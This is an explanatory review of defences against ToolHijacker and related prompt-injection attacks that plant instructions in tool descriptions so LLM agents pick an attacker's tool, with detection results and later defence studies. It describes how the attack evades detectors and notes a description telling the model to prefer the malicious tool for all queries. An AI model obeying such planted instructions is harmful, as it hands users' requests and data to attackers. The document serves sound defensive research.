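Known-answer detection uses a second language model as a checker. The software tells the checker to repeat a phrase, in this case "Hello World!", and to ignore the suspect text that follows. If the checker fails to repeat the phrase, the text has probably diverted it, so the software flags the text. DataSentinel works in the same way, but its developers used a method based on game theory to train the checker to catch more attacks. Shi and colleagues later added DataSentinel to their paper, and it appears in the abstract of the August 2025 revision.

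Perplexity measures how hard text is for a language model to predict. Garbled text scores higher than fluent prose, so a perplexity check flags anything above a threshold. Shi and colleagues set the threshold using 100 genuine tool documents, aiming to flag no more than about 1% of genuine ones. A windowed version scores short stretches of the text separately, which helps it catch a strange phrase in an otherwise normal description.

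The detection tests used ten malicious documents per library for each version of the attack, far fewer cases than the tests of trained models used. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts and combines the two libraries.

| Detector | Caught, answers-only version (of 20) | Caught, internal-calculations version (of 20) | Genuine tools wrongly flagged (of 9,849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
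| DataSentinel | 0 | 2 | 252 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 3 | 84 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0 | 7 | 289 |

No detector caught any of the 20 documents from the answers-only version. A detector that catches up to about 15% of such documents could still miss all 20 by chance, so the result shows that detection is poor but not that it is impossible. The preprint's figures come from even fewer documents. It reported that windowed perplexity missed 85.71% of the answers-only documents, or six out of seven.

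Windowed perplexity worked best against the version that uses internal calculations. Shi and colleagues explain that this version changes the text token by token, which can make it less readable. On MetaTool, the check caught five of the ten documents with no false alarms. On ToolBench, it caught two of ten and wrongly flagged about 289 genuine tools, so fewer than 1% of its alerts were correct. A different threshold would probably not have helped much, because ordinary perplexity scored 0.64 and windowed perplexity 0.74 on a measure that covers all thresholds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

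People did no better at spotting malicious tools. Six participants looked for seven of them in lists of 200, 400 and 600 ToolBench tools, and missed at least five every time. The best result was two found in the longest list, but 30% of the genuine tools were also wrongly flagged. Flagging 30% of the list at random would find about two on average. With six participants and six combinations of list and attack version, each result may come from a single person.

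### Do the descriptions really look ordinary?

Shi and colleagues say the defences fail because the malicious descriptions contain no jarring or irrelevant instructions and stay close to the task and the tool's function. This explanation fits the known-answer results well, since a sentence about which tool to choose is unlikely to stop the checker from repeating "Hello World!". It also fits the perplexity results for the answers-only version, since a language model writes those descriptions in normal sentences.

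But the descriptions are not entirely ordinary. An example on the conference slides by Shi and colleagues plainly instructs the model to prefer the malicious tool for all queries. In a user study by Dai and colleagues comparing descriptions from several attacks, participants ranked ToolHijacker's as the second most suspicious, after one with a tag reading "IMPORTANT". The two human studies don't necessarily conflict, because ranking a few descriptions is easier than finding seven in a list of hundreds.

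This suggests that the tested detectors check for the wrong feature. They check for text that derails a model or reads strangely, but the suspicious feature here is a tool description that tells the reader what to choose. *ToolFlood* says that filters giving less weight to instruction-like or overly generic descriptions can partly reduce attacks of this kind, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

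### What Shi and the co-authors recommend

In the NDSS abstract, Shi and colleagues say that current defences are insufficient and that researchers urgently need to develop new ones. They also call current defences "inadequate" in their slides. In the preprint, they suggest studying attacks that combine tool selection with tool calling, the next step, in which the agent uses the tool. The ToolHijacker experiments stop before tool calling.

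The evidence supports the claim that the six defences tested in the paper are insufficient. The support is weaker for defences in general, because the paper doesn't test rewriting tool descriptions, vetting publishers or limiting what a chosen tool can do. Shi and colleagues call for new defences but don't propose a design for one, although Shi also co-authored SafeAgent, a separate work on protecting agents.

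In the preprint's ethics statement, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit the weakness they describe, and name developers and users of language model systems among those at risk. They argue that drawing attention to the problem will help make applications safer. They do not mention notifying any vendor there, but in the conference version they say they notified OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain, which makes software for building agents.

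The paper's six authors take all of these positions jointly. The sources found include no interview, post or talk in which Shi speaks alone, and no comment by Shi on wider risks from AI.

### Later defences tested on tool selection

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant later test. The attacker is a tool provider who wants more business than equally capable competitors and keeps rewriting a tool's name and description until agents choose it more often. For each task, the agent sees five suitable tools without using a retriever, so an unbiased agent would pick each about 20% of the time.

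Their main defence is to have the agent's own model rewrite every tool description in neutral language before choosing a tool. Averaged over six models, this cut the promoted tool's share of choices from 56% to 39%. The effect was large for DeepSeek's chat model (82% to 49%) and small for the open model GPT-OSS (74% to 63%). Rewriting worked much better against a fixed sales pitch added to the end of a description, cutting the promoted tool's average share from 65% to 27%.

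When Sneh and colleagues let the attacker practise against an agent that used the defence, the average rose again to about 49%. One reason may be that the defence rewrites only descriptions, while the attacker also controls the tool's name. In one of their tests, two tools that were identical except that one's name ended in "1" and the other's in "2" had very different selection rates.

Sneh and colleagues say in their abstract that perplexity filtering also reduces bias, but their experiments don't really support this. The promoted descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals on average, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely, so they conclude that a simple threshold is ineffective. They suggest combining perplexity with length, because their attack produced unusually long descriptions. This combination would be less useful against ToolHijacker, whose documents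 are about as long as genuine ones.

None of the sources found tests neutral rewriting against ToolHijacker. It might work better there than against ToolTweak, since a neutral description should leave out an instruction to always prefer one tool. The attacker's tool would probably still be shortlisted, because an accurate summary of what it does would still resemble users' requests. The rewriting model might also follow the injected instruction instead of removing it.

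*TRUSTDESC* (2026) presents a more thorough approach, a system that ignores the publisher's description of a tool and generates a new one from the tool's code. The researchers collected seven published attacks that worked through tool descriptions, and none of the malicious instructions or misleading terms appeared in the new versions. Seven is a small number, and the method needs access to the code, which a user may not have if the tool runs on the publisher's server. The publisher also still chooses the names of functions and variables in the code, and the researchers separately tested whether an attacker could use those names to influence the new description.

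### Defences tested on other injections

Some defences have done extremely well against ordinary prompt injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model to find and delete injected instructions in incoming data before the agent sees it. (The first author is Tianneng Shi of UC Berkeley, not Jiawen Shi, but Neil Gong co-authored this paper too.) It was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals in 629 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded when GPT-4.1 was the checking model.

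This is strong evidence that a capable model can spot many injections, but AgentDojo's injections differ from ToolHijacker's. AgentDojo's appear in the results that tools return, such as a list of bank transactions, and tell the agent to do something the user did not ask for. The checking model can notice that mismatch, but a malicious tool description may not create one. The kind of injection also mattered for DataSentinel, which missed 49% of the contaminated data on AgentDojo and 95% of ToolHijacker's documents (38 of 40).

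In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that defences often do worse outside the tests their developers chose. They ran eight defences on 13 datasets covering tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, with injections that promoted products, added phishing links or reported false errors. PromptArmor reduced the success rate of a standard attack only from 72% to 58%, and that of an attack that adapted to each defence from 99% to 92%. In their test on AgentDojo, however, PromptArmor reduced attack success from 42% to 6%, so its weak results elsewhere are probably due at least partly to the different injections.

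A newer version of SecAlign was much more effective in this evaluation and held the adaptive attack to a 21% success rate. But it also made the model less useful, lowering the average score on users' tasks from 74% to 58% when there was no attack.

The part of PIArena closest to tool selection is an experiment in which the attacker's aim matches the user's task. The user asks a factual question, and the attacker plants false information that leads the model to a wrong answer. The planted text need not contain any instruction. These are the success rates for some of the defences:

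| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| PromptArmor | 82% |
| SecAlign (newer version) | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 44% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% |

Attention Tracker flagged so much harmless text that the system answered no questions correctly even without an attack, so its apparently excellent result is misleading. Geng and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental, because neither the model nor the defence can tell whether the information is true. Tool descriptions raise the same difficulty, since the wording of a claim that a tool finds the best-rated gifts doesn't show whether the claim is true.

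### Checks outside the model

If the text alone can't show whether a tool is malicious, other checks are needed too. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) lists three kinds built for tool use: scanners that examine tools in advance, firewalls that operate while the agent runs, and security frameworks for MCP. It also reports that existing defences still work against MCP-ITP, an earlier attack through tool descriptions, so some attacks in this family are easier to stop than others.

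Vetting tools before they enter the library addresses ToolHijacker most directly, since the attack can't begin until the malicious document is there. Reviewers should not rely on the description, given how badly the six participants did, but could check who published the tool and what its code does. Because an MCP tool's description can change after approval, the operator would also need to block or review such changes.

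Limiting an agent's permissions is meant to reduce the damage when it chooses a bad tool. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, survey defences including enforced security policies, checks on the agent's actions and agents redesigned to resist injection. Two of the six common causes of failure they found were loose control over which tools an agent may select and loose control over the settings it passes to them. One of their new attacks exploited both weaknesses and raised the success rate against some defences up to fourfold.

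The survey's results don't carry over directly to ToolHijacker, because Ji and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy and that only the results tools return may be malicious. They note that earlier work makes the same assumption. A policy that did not depend on the description could still help, for example by preventing a gift-finding tool from reading the user's email. But it could not stop the tool from misusing the information it needs for its job, such as the user's budget and what they are shopping for.
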